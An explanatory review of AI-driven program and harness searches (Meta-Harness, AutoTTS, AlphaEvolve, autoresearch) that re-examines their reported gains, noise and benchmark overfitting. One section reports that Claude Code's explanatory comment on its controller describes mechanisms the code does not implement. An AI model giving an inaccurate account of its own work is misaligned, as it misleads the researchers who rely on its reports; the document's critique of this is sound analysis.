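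Meta-Harness provides stronger evidence because it has more candidates and a much richer record. Each candidate has a directory containing its source code, scores and traces, which include prompts, tool calls and model outputs. A single evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of records, far more than the agent, Claude Code, can read at once. It therefore searches the directories with ordinary command-line tools and opens the files it considers useful. In one run it read a median of 82 files per round, of which about 41% were code from earlier candidates and 40% were traces.

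Most earlier systems instead pass the model a small selection of past results. Lee and colleagues estimate that AlphaEvolve provides about 22,000 tokens of context per step. Meta-Harness also has no rule for which earlier candidate to build on, so the agent may combine ideas from several or start again.

To test how much the traces helped, Lee and colleagues ran the text classification search in three versions. The agent could see earlier code and scores in all three. In one version it also got summaries written by a language model, and in another it got the full traces.

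| What the agent sees besides code | Median candidate | Best candidate | Candidates above the no-examples baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median candidate produced with full traces beat the best candidate from either of the other versions. Summaries hardly helped, perhaps because they left out the details that explained a failure.

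Both studies favour traces, but the effect sizes aren't comparable. The Meta-Harness figures are search-set accuracies across many candidates, while the AutoTTS figures describe one selected controller on three benchmarks. The tasks also differ. An AutoTTS controller makes a few kinds of decision about stored answers, and its code and scores already show much of its behaviour. A harness works over a long series of examples, and one bad choice can cause an error much later, so traces should be more useful for harnesses.

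### What Meta-Harness found

The first version of the Meta-Harness paper reports a typical run of about 60 candidates over 20 rounds. A later workshop version by Lee and colleagues gives figures for each task instead.

| Task | Rounds | Candidates | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 20 | 40 | 4 hours | $100–200 |
| Maths with retrieved examples | 40 | 109 | 8 hours | $800 |
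| TerminalBench-2 | 10 | 10 | 40–48 hours | $700 |

In the classification task, a model receives labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selects which ones to store and show it later. The harness selected from Meta-Harness's search averaged 48.6% on the test sets of three datasets. The best hand-designed harness, ACE, averaged 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. Most of the gain came from a dataset about criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, the selected harness scored two points lower than ACE. Across nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% to ACE's 70.2%, which is good evidence that it works beyond its original tasks.

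For maths, the harness retrieves solved problems that may help with a new one. The search used 250 problems, and the final test used 200 others at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Averaged over five models, accuracy rose from 34.1% without retrieval to 38.8% with the harness. Retrieving examples with BM25, a standard keyword search, already gave 37.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the harness's own retrieval method.

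Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. For the other four, the average gain is 5.1 points over no retrieval and 1.1 points over BM25. The improvement therefore carries over to new models, but the search added little to ordinary retrieval.

These runs also took human work beforehand. Lee and colleagues found that the instructions written for the agent affected the quality of the search more than the number of rounds or candidates did. They recommend improving the instructions with a few short trial runs before a full run. The reported candidate counts and costs don't include this preparation.

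### Searching and testing on the same tasks

TerminalBench-2 has 89 difficult tasks that an AI agent must complete on the command line. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on this same benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, their harness passed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it started from. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it passed 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next best harness. Each lead amounts to at most about two tasks.

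The first version of the paper defends this choice as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark. The workshop version keeps that argument but adds that the result is evidence of "automated benchmark adaptation" and not an independent estimate of how well the harness generalises. Lee and colleagues inspected the code and searched it for text copied from particular tasks. Such checks can catch a stored answer or a task name, but would miss a general-looking choice that happens to suit these 89 tasks. In the released prompt, *meta-harness-terminal-bench-2*, they ask the agent to prefer general changes, but this again depends on the agent following the instruction.

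The search log records the agent's reasoning. Its first two candidates each combined a bug fix with new instructions to clean up files, and both scored below the starting harness. The agent blamed the shared instructions. It restored the original instructions, kept the bug fixes and recovered most of the lost score. Three more candidates also failed to beat the starting harness. The seventh candidate, which became the winner, left the existing code unchanged and added a summary of the installed software and available files to the model's first prompt.

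Lee and colleagues present the log as an example of causal reasoning, but the scores behind it are noisy. The starting harness scored 64.4%, and the first three candidates scored 58.9%, 57.8% and 63.3%. These percentages match 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 attempts. With 90 attempts, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the first two candidates' lower scores could easily be due to chance. The scores alone don't establish the agent's explanation, but it may still be right, since the agent had also read the traces.

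The starting score in the log is also ten points below the 74.7% that the same harness gets on the full benchmark. This may be because the released prompt calls for scoring candidates on a "hard split" of the tasks. Even if the search used only those tasks, the final test still included them.

The count of ten candidates may also understate how much searching produced the result. In the last round, the agent cited a lesson from a separate, earlier run, where one instruction had apparently raised the score by 18 points. The candidate for which it cited this lesson didn't win, but this shows that information can pass between runs that the paper counts separately.

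A better test would use tasks that had no role in the search. *TransHarness* (2026) treats overfitting to a benchmark as the main problem in harness search, and it measures harnesses on separate target tasks. In one comparison, its harness solved 259 of 339 runs and the starting harness solved 248. The net gain of 11 is the difference between the 44 runs that only the new harness solved and the 33 that only the starting harness solved. When a new harness changes so many individual results, a lead of one or two tasks on the search benchmark is weak evidence that it will do better on new tasks.

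## The algorithm Claude Code found and how well it works

The AutoTTS search produced a program called the Confidence Momentum Controller. It runs several branches in parallel, counts the answers of those that have finished, and stops once confidence in the leading answer has been high for long enough. Zheng and colleagues published the full code, so readers can work out how the controller behaves at each budget and check the agent's description of it.

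### Confidence from finished answers

When a branch finishes, its answer goes into a pool. The controller measures confidence in the pool's leading answer with ASC's formula, which gives 0.75 after one answer.

The controller uses answers from unfinished branches only to decide which branches to extend or drop, and doesn't count them towards confidence. This is a sensible precaution. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reran a method that stops a single chain of reasoning once several intermediate answers in a row agree. The method saved 77–90% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by 56–70 percentage points. Relying on intermediate answers is less risky when a method compares many branches, as Parallel-Probe's results show.

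Instead of acting on the latest confidence, as ASC does, the controller uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new reading with the average so far:

new *S* = (1 − *α*) × old *S* + *α* × *c*.

Here *c* is the current confidence, *S* is the smoothed confidence and *α* is the weight on the new reading. *S* starts at zero, so if *c* jumped to 1 and stayed there, *S* would equal 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ after *n* updates.

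| Updates at full confidence | *S* at β = 0.5 (*α* = 0.5, threshold 0.91) | *S* at β = 1 (*α* = 0.3, threshold 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.938 (passes) | 0.760 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.972 (passes) |

The controller therefore needs four updates at β = 0.5 and ten at β = 1. The code updates *S* twice per round, once before and once after it extends the branches, so these take two and five rounds.

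### What happens in a round

The budget parameter β determines all twelve internal settings. The table gives their values at the two budgets for which Zheng and colleagues report results.

| Setting | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches at the start | 5 | 8 |
| Most branches it may open | 34 | 64 |
| Warm-up, in rounds | 6 | 10 |
| Fewest finished answers before it may stop | 4 | 5 |
| Smoothing weight *α* | 0.5 | 0.3 |
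| Threshold for smoothed confidence | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Window for measuring the trend, in rounds | 5 | 8 |
| Largest fall in *S* that still allows stopping | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Largest rise in *S* that still allows new branches | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| New branches per round | 2 | 4 |
| Steps per round for a branch that agrees with the leader | 2 | 3 |
| Rounds of disagreement before it drops a branch | 8 | 12 |

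In each round, the controller first updates *S*. It then drops any branch whose answer has differed from the pool's leading answer for too many rounds in a row, but always keeps at least two branches running. Next, it extends every remaining branch by one or more steps of 500 tokens. During the warm-up, each branch gets one step. Afterwards, branches whose latest answer matches the leading answer get two or three steps, and the others still get one.

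The controller then updates *S* again and checks whether to stop. It stops only if the warm-up is over, enough branches have finished, *S* has reached the threshold, and *S* has not fallen by more than a small amount over the window. Otherwise, if *S* is rising slowly or not at all, the controller opens new branches. It can start opening them halfway through the warm-up.

If all branches finish or drop out before the test succeeds, the controller returns the most common finished answer. A dropped branch is normally not counted.

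### Four early answers that agree

To see what the smoothing does, suppose β is 0.5, the warm-up is over and no branch has finished. Four branches then finish in the same round with the same answer. After that, either no other branch finishes for a while, or two more finish in the next round and both give a different answer.

| Round | *c*, nobody else finishes | *S* | *c*, two branches disagree | *S* |
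|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 (stops) | 0.77 | 0.77 (continues) |

ASC would have stopped in both versions, because four identical answers already exceed its threshold of 0.95. The controller waits two more rounds, which is long enough for the disagreement to show up.

At β = 1, four identical answers are never enough, because their exact confidence of 0.969 is just below the 0.97 threshold. Five give 0.984, and *S* then takes six more rounds to pass. In that time, a branch that agrees with the leader can write 9,000 tokens. The average branch in the held-out tests is about 17,000 tokens long, so other branches are likely to finish and add their answers. A larger β therefore delays the decision and also brings in more votes.

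The extra steps also mean that an early leader can gain support partly because of the schedule. Branches that agree with the leader run two or three times as fast as the rest, so they finish and enter the pool sooner, and branches that disagree may be dropped before they can vote. ASC's formula assumes that the order in which answers arrive doesn't depend on what they are, so a confidence of 0.91 in this controller doesn't mean a 91% chance that a full vote would agree.

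### Where the code differs from its description

Claude Code wrote a long comment above the program to explain its design. Several parts of that explanation don't match what the code does.

The comment describes a priority queue that gives each round's limited budget first to the branches with the most steps so far. The code sorts the branches this way but has no such budget. It extends every active branch, by a number of steps that depends only on whether the branch agrees with the leader. The order therefore doesn't affect how far any branch runs. At most, it could change which answer wins a tied vote, by changing the order in which answers enter the pool.

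One setting in the rule for opening new branches works backwards. According to the comment, a high β should let the controller add branches even while confidence is growing moderately. But the controller opens branches only when the rise in *S* is at or below a limit, and that limit falls from 0.025 at β = 0.5 to 0.01 at β = 1. If *S* has risen by 0.02 over the window, the controller adds branches at β = 0.5 but not at β = 1. This breaks the prompt's rule that a larger β should make the controller spend more readily. The effect on total spending is probably small, because a larger β also raises the maximum number of branches and the number opened at a time.

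The trend requirement in the stopping test, which gives the controller its name, rarely matters either. When *S* first reaches the threshold, all its earlier values were lower, so the trend must be upwards. The requirement can block a stop only if *S* had already passed the threshold before stopping was allowed, which in practice means during the warm-up. By the end of the warm-up, the oldest branches have written only 3,500 tokens at β = 0.5 and 5,500 at β = 1, and few branches on hard competition problems finish that early. The smoothing alone protects against brief spikes in confidence.

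The controller is also less adaptive on hard questions than its description suggests. Until a branch finishes, confidence stays at zero, which the code treats as a stall, so it adds branches on a fixed schedule. At β = 0.5, it adds two per round from the fourth round and reaches its maximum of 34 in the eighteenth. At β = 1, it reaches 64 in the nineteenth. By then the oldest branches have written about 10,000 tokens, so any question on which no branch has finished gets the full number of branches. At β = 0.5, the first answer stops the controller from adding branches for six rounds, unless other answers arrive in the meantime.

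This doesn't affect the published scores, because the evaluator ran the code, not the comment. But it makes the agent's explanation a poor guide to why the controller works. Zheng and colleagues repeat parts of that explanation in their own analysis, including its account of the trend's role.

### Results on the held-out problems

The table below gives each method's average accuracy on AIME25 and HMMT25, with the average number of tokens per problem. The last row averages the four models.

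| Model | SC@64 | ASC | Controller, β = 0.5 | Controller, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.5%, 914k | 23.5%, 617k | 21.8%, 254k | 24.6%, 481k |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3%, 1,094k | 34.3%, 594k | 38.6%, 344k | 40.6%, 646k |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1%, 1,128k | 60.2%, 333k | 59.8%, 349k | 60.5%, 649k |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8%, 1,196k | 62.8%, 486k | 61.1%, 379k | 62.7%, 711k |
| Average | 45.2%, 1,083k | 45.2%, 507k | 45.3%, 331k | 47.1%, 622k |

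One entry differs from the paper, which prints an average of 23.2% for SC@64 and ASC with Qwen3-0.6B. The scores on the two benchmarks are 28.9% and 18.1%, which average 23.5%. The paper's overall average of 45.2% is also correct only if this entry is 23.5%.

The main claim for β = 0.5 is that it uses 69.5% fewer tokens than SC@64 at the same average accuracy, 45.3% against 45.2%. But the change in accuracy varies widely between models. Calculated from the paper's table, it is −1.75 points on the 0.6B model (−1.4 with the printed average), +4.3 on 1.7B, about −0.3 on 4B and −1.7 on 8B. The gain on Qwen3-1.7B offsets the losses on the other three. Without that model, the average loss is about 1.3 points, which many users would still accept to save this many tokens.

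At β = 1, the controller averages 1.9 points more than SC@64 and uses 43% fewer tokens. Most of the gain again comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which improves by 6.25 points, while the other three models improve by 0.4 points on average. Zheng and colleagues report that the controller beats every hand-written method on average in three of the four models, but on Qwen3-4B it beats Parallel-Probe by only 0.1 points (60.5% to 60.4%).

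The two held-out benchmarks have only 60 problems between them, so the 4.3-point gain on Qwen3-1.7B equals between two and three problems, and each of the two larger losses equals about one.

Which models gain most from the controller also depends on the benchmark. On AIME24, the search set, the controller at β = 1 beats SC@64 by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 5.4 on Qwen3-8B, but loses by 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B. On the held-out problems, the two larger models gain almost nothing and the 1.7B model gains most. These results are not good evidence that the controller suits one size of model better than another. The token saving varies much less, ranging from 68% to 72% across the models at β = 0.5.

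On all four models, the controller at β = 1 at least matches the average accuracy of Parallel-Probe, the newest of the hand-written methods, and uses 18–33% fewer tokens. But Parallel-Probe was also designed to shorten waiting times, which the AutoTTS paper doesn't report.

### A harder comparison: ASC

ASC matches the accuracy of SC@64 with less than half the tokens, so it is the harder method to beat. The controller at β = 0.5 uses 35% fewer tokens than ASC in total across the four models. The saving is 30% if we instead average the four models' percentage savings, the calculation that reproduces the paper's figure of 69.5%.

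The token saving is 59% on Qwen3-0.6B, but on Qwen3-4B the controller uses more tokens than ASC and is less accurate, scoring 59.8% with 349,000 tokens against ASC's 60.2% with 333,000. At β = 1, the controller beats ASC by 1.9 points on average but uses 23% more tokens. At that setting on Qwen3-4B, it uses nearly twice as many tokens as ASC for a gain of about a quarter of a point.

The comparison with ASC on Qwen3-4B depends on which run of ASC is used. In the Parallel-Probe paper, Zheng and colleagues report 60.1% accuracy at about 406,000 tokens for ASC on the same model and benchmarks. Compared with that run, the controller at β = 0.5 would use 14% fewer tokens and be slightly less accurate. The two papers give identical ASC figures for the other three models, and neither explains why the Qwen3-4B figures differ.

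Counting the tokens used by probes could narrow the gap further, since ASC uses only final answers and needs no probes. If the AutoTTS totals leave probes out, as its cost formula allows, adding them at the PersonTTS rate of about 30 tokens each would reduce the overall saving against ASC from 35% to about 31%.

The total token count also doesn't reflect ASC's long waits. The controller can extend its branches in parallel, so it should answer much sooner than ASC. The controller may therefore be the better choice for a user who cares about time, even on Qwen3-4B, but someone would have to measure this.

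A smaller majority vote would also be a useful comparison. At β = 0.5 the controller uses about as many tokens as a vote over 20 branches, but the only majority vote in the main results is over 64. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) used other models and different benchmarks, but its results suggest that a smaller vote loses little accuracy. A vote over 32 samples scored 78.3%, and a vote over 256 scored 78.7%.

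The AutoTTS paper does compare methods at matched budgets in a set of curves, by limiting how many branches ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe may sample. The controller's curve is mostly above the others. But the curves cover only four of the eight combinations of model and held-out benchmark, and the controller at β = 1 had the highest accuracy on all four in the main results. The curves leave out the three combinations in which a hand-written method scored higher: Qwen3-0.6B on HMMT25, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on AIME25.

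### A different model and a different subject

Zheng and colleagues also tested the controller, unchanged, outside its original setting. One test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The other used Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Llama model on HMMT25 | Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA-Diamond |
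|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 26.7%, 986k | 41.3%, 510k |
| ASC | 26.5%, 583k | 41.0%, 186k |
| ESC | 26.7%, 952k | 41.3%, 392k |
| Controller, β = 0.5 | 26.3%, 279k | 41.6%, 151k |
| Controller, β = 1 | 27.2%, 534k | 41.6%, 270k |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. On GPQA-Diamond, the controller's lead over ASC is about one question. The reduction in token use is more convincing. At β = 0.5, the controller uses roughly 70% fewer tokens than SC@64 in both tests, as it did in the main experiments. It uses 52% fewer tokens than ASC on the Llama model and 19% fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

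This is good evidence that the controller's settings aren't tied to Qwen models or to competition maths, but the tests were limited. The Llama model was tested only on maths, and the science questions were given only to the model that gained most in the main results. Neither test included Parallel-Probe.

### Why stopping early might improve accuracy

The controller ignores most of the available reasoning but can still beat a vote over all of it, possibly because the branches it ignores are worse than average.

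In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models and compared the answers with the shortest, the longest and a random reasoning chain. On three maths competitions, the shortest chain was the most accurate on average for every model. With the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, the shortest chains were right 71.1% of the time, random ones 68.9% and the longest 56.7%. Harder questions need longer reasoning, but among several attempts at the same question, the longer ones tend to be less accurate.

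Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method called short-*m*@*k*, which starts *k* branches together, stops them all when the first *m* have finished, and takes a vote among those *m*. With *m* = 3, it beat an ordinary majority vote at every compute budget they tested and was up to 33% faster.

The Confidence Momentum Controller also counts the branches that finish first and usually stops before the longest ones end, but it waits for agreement instead of a fixed number of answers. Some of its gain on Qwen3-1.7B could therefore come from leaving out long branches rather than from trends or extra steps. Zheng and colleagues didn't include short-*m*@*k* among their baselines. They could test it in their replay environment with little compute, since the method needs only the length and final answer of each branch.

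### Would people have designed it?

The controller uses trends to decide when to stop, links the number of branches to changes in confidence, gives extra steps to branches that agree, and drops branches cautiously. Zheng and colleagues argue that these four mechanisms together show a complexity that would be "difficult to arrive at through manual intuition alone". The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* went further than the paper, reporting that the researchers considered such a design nearly impossible to produce by hand.

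Most of the parts had precedents, and the agent had access to several of them. ASC supplied the measure of confidence and the idea of sampling more when confidence is low. Parallel-Probe supplied the warm-up and the rule for dropping branches that keep disagreeing, and it also waits for a majority to last before stopping. Exponential smoothing is a standard way to handle noisy readings. The prompt's design advice listed the number of steps per branch as a possible setting.

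The combination seems to be new. None of the four hand-written baselines opens branches according to how confidence is changing, or gives more steps to the branches that agree with the leader. But that doesn't show it was hard to think of. The paper gives no evidence about what people could have designed themselves, for example if a group of researchers had worked with the same replay environment for a few days. Members of the same team had designed Parallel-Probe by hand only three months earlier.

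The controller's complexity is a weaker argument than it looks, because parts of it do nothing useful. The sorting has no effect on how steps are allocated, the trend requirement hardly ever applies, and one setting works against its stated purpose. A person who wrote this program would probably have removed these parts after testing them. Nobody has published such a test for this controller, and the ablations in the AutoTTS paper change how the search runs rather than removing the controller's mechanisms one at a time. A version with only smoothed confidence, a minimum number of finished answers and a gradual increase in branches might do just as well.

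A more defensible claim is that a coding agent took less than three hours to write a controller that is competitive with the best hand-written methods and often better. That would be useful even if a good researcher could have had the same idea.

### Replications and newer methods

No one seems to have independently replicated these results yet. PersonTTS is the only later paper known to run the controller. It uses the controller as a baseline under a different kind of score, and it shares AutoTTS's lead author, Tong Zheng. All the accuracy and token figures above come from replay. A live test would show whether the savings hold when a server has to pause, extend and drop branches in real time.

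People have continued to design such methods by hand. *MARS* (June 2026) also runs branches in parallel and uses their intermediate answers to stop them early. *Funnel of Thoughts* (August 2026) prunes branches during generation and uses ASC as one of its main comparisons. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (October) presents TACS, which reached 79.5% accuracy with 18% of the compute of a 256-sample vote. In the same test, ASC reached 78.7% with 36%.

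The results for TACS and the AutoTTS controller aren't directly comparable, because the models, benchmarks and size of the full vote all differ. Still, TACS used about half as many tokens as ASC and was slightly more accurate, while the AutoTTS controller at β = 0.5 used about two thirds as many tokens as ASC at equal accuracy. Running both on the same stored branches would show whether the agent's design still outperforms the methods people have written since.

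## How AlphaEvolve and other program searches differ

AutoTTS tested five candidates, and Claude Code could study each one in detail before it wrote the next. Most program searches instead generate hundreds or thousands of candidates, and ordinary code chooses which ones to show the language model. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced a third design, autoresearch, in March 2026. Autoresearch keeps one program and accepts a change only if the score improves.

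The three designs differ mainly in how they use earlier attempts. Recent tests suggest that this often matters less than how people set up the problem.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

To use AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude, but it has to run. AlphaEvolve may rewrite only the blocks of code marked with special comments. The person can also add background such as equations, advice or research papers.

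AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. The program database picks a parent from the earlier candidates, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
2. A prompt builder combines these programs and their scores with the person's instructions.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to make a child program, and the evaluator scores it.
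5. The child enters the database with its scores, and later cycles can pick it as a parent.

Many cycles run at the same time. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

The evaluator can also test candidates in stages, starting with a small, easy test and running harder tests only on the promising ones. This leaves more compute for those candidates, and AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one of them. In its predecessor, FunSearch, each evaluation could take at most 20 minutes on a single processor. FunSearch also drew millions of samples from its model to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines.

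### How the database keeps variety

AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models, to keep the population diverse. If the database always picked the highest-scoring program as the parent, the population would soon consist of near-copies of that program.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features other than their main score, and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to speed up computation on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. Suppose the best short program scores 0.70 and the best long one scores 0.74. A new short program that scores 0.72 would replace the old short one, even though it scores lower than the long one. Keeping it can be useful because it may contain an idea that leads to a higher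 score after a few more edits.

An island model divides the population into groups, called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. A program that outscores the rest early on can then dominate its own island without immediately displacing the programs on other islands.

Scoring programs on several measures also adds variety. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for several measures often improved the result on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model a wider range of examples.

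### A mathematical result and an engineering result

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Nobody had improved on 49 for complex matrices in 56 years, at least with methods that also work recursively on larger matrices.

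A smaller example shows how such a saving is possible. Multiplying *a* + *bi* by *c* + *di* normally takes four multiplications: *ac*, *bd*, *ad* and *bc*. Three are enough:

*P* = *ac*, *Q* = *bd*, *R* = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*).

The real part of the answer is *P* − *Q* and the imaginary part is *R* − *P* − *Q*. Expanding *R* gives *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd*, so the imaginary part equals *ad* + *bc*, as it should. The method uses more additions but one fewer multiplication, and a few lines of algebra prove that it works for all numbers.

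AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The program began as a standard numerical optimiser. Over 15 edits, the language models changed its initialisation, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pushed values towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounds each value to the nearest whole or half number, so a method that is only approximately right doesn't count. The same approach improved the best known multiplication count for 14 matrix sizes. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, for example, the count fell from 66 to 63.

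AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule for Borg, the system that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

### AlphaEvolve and its open versions in 2026

Researchers outside Google could not use AlphaEvolve when it first appeared, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted. It became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, at a price that depends on the size of the task and the length of the search (Zhong, 2026, *Google's AlphaEvolve officially launches*, on the Chinese technology site IT168). Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a worker process that runs each candidate in an isolated test environment and sends the scores to the database.

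Customers still have to turn their goal into an evaluator and a starting program, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their problem statements. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing what the system produced without it.

Several open versions follow the same basic design. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvolve as a baseline with a MAP-Elites-style archive. To use fewer samples, ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which language model to use for the next edit. CodeEvolve uses islands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and, with equal budgets,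 beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine.

### Autoresearch: one file, one score, five minutes

Karpathy's public repository, Karpathy (2026), *autoresearch*, sets a coding agent the task of improving the code that trains a small language model. Three files matter:

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Data preparation and the evaluator | Nobody |
| train.py | The model, the optimiser and the training loop | The agent |
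| program.md | Instructions for the agent | The person |

The agent changes train.py, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it and tries something else. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on, and lower is better. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

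The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each example, but it processes fewer examples in five minutes, so it does better only if the extra learning per example outweighs the smaller number of examples. However, the winning settings depend on the hardware, and a different model may do best on a faster chip.

The best-known run was larger. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy kept nothing from about 97% of the experiments. When he applied the 20 changes to a larger model, training took 11% less time.

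That run used a private version of autoresearch, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's record of training times. It can't have consisted of five-minute experiments run one after another, because only 576 fit into two days. The agent worked on a model of depth 12, and the larger model had depth 24. The training time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight graphics processors.

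The 11% speed-up also depended on a choice by Karpathy. The agent's changes let the model learn more from the same data, so he shortened training by cutting the data from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per parameter. A slightly different ratio would have changed the reported figure slightly.

The benchmark score used to decide whether a model matches GPT-2 is noisy. Before the agent's changes, seven identical training runs averaged 0.257 and ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three missed the threshold of 0.2565. After the changes, five runs averaged 0.269 with less training data. That average is higher than the best earlier run, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The gains also carried over to a model twice as deep, which is better evidence than another good score on the small model.

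### A population, a full history or a single path

The table compares the three designs.

| | Managed population | One agent with the full history | Keep-if-better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AlphaEvolve | AutoTTS | autoresearch |
| What the model sees | A few earlier programs and their scores | All earlier code, scores and traces | The current code and earlier experiments |
| Starting point for the next candidate | A parent picked by the database | Whatever the agent finds useful | The best version so far |
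| What happens to a worse candidate | It may survive if it adds variety | It stays in the record | The loop discards its code |
| Typical number of candidates | Thousands | Five | About 100 a night |

Systems can combine these designs. PersonTTS, for example, pairs a keep-if-better rule with feedback on earlier rounds. An autoresearch agent can also learn from failed experiments, even after their code is gone.

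A keep-if-better loop is the easiest to build and check, since each accepted change is a short edit to one file. However, it can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose a training script scores 0.990, where lower is better. A larger batch of data per step makes the score 0.992, and a higher learning rate makes it 0.993, but the two together bring it down to 0.985. A loop that tests one change at a time rejects both. A search that keeps a population of programs could retain the larger-batch version and add the higher learning rate later. An agent with a good memory could also think of trying them together.

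The loop can also collect changes that don't help. A change may pass because of a lucky run, or become harmful after later changes, and nothing in the basic loop removes it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found this when its agents competed to train a model in as few steps as possible. After the main search, it removed components one at a time to find which were needed. In the most thorough round, the agent also retuned some settings. This round cut about 20 steps from the record because some components had been doing harm. Pruning took only about 5% of all runs.

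An agent that reads the whole history can avoid these problems only if it uses the history well. The closest test of this is in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine methods on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three separate runs. Some methods adjusted a fixed set of 14 settings, such as model depth and learning rate, while one let an agent rewrite the training code.

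| Method | Average best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| TPE, a classical tuning method | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur, a classical method combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

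The agent that could only choose settings barely improved on the starting score of about 0.991. It made very small changes and settled early in one region. Two other methods gave a language model the full list of past trials, yet 48% and 61% of their trials still ran out of memory, about as many as with random settings. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble keeping track of a search. But those two methods used a 27-billion-parameter model, and trials ran out of memory less often when stronger models edited the code.

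In Ferreira and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as TPE. The two averages differ by 0.0002, while each method varied by about ten times as much between runs. The paper also concludes that even the strongest agents fall short of the best classical method, but these figures don't really support that for Opus 4.6. Centaur did best by using a classical optimiser to keep track of the search and taking a suggestion from the language model in 30% of trials.

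### What drives the gains

A rising score doesn't show whether a search has found a new idea or just better numbers for an old one. Pelleriti and colleagues studied this using records from 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, and each lasted 100 rounds.

A language model sorted every edit into nine types. The most common was changing numerical settings. Edits to a program's overall structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.55 times as high. The odds for adding an outside software library appeared to be 3.58 times as high, but only 104 edits were of this type, and it was the only type whose automatic labels failed a check against human labels.

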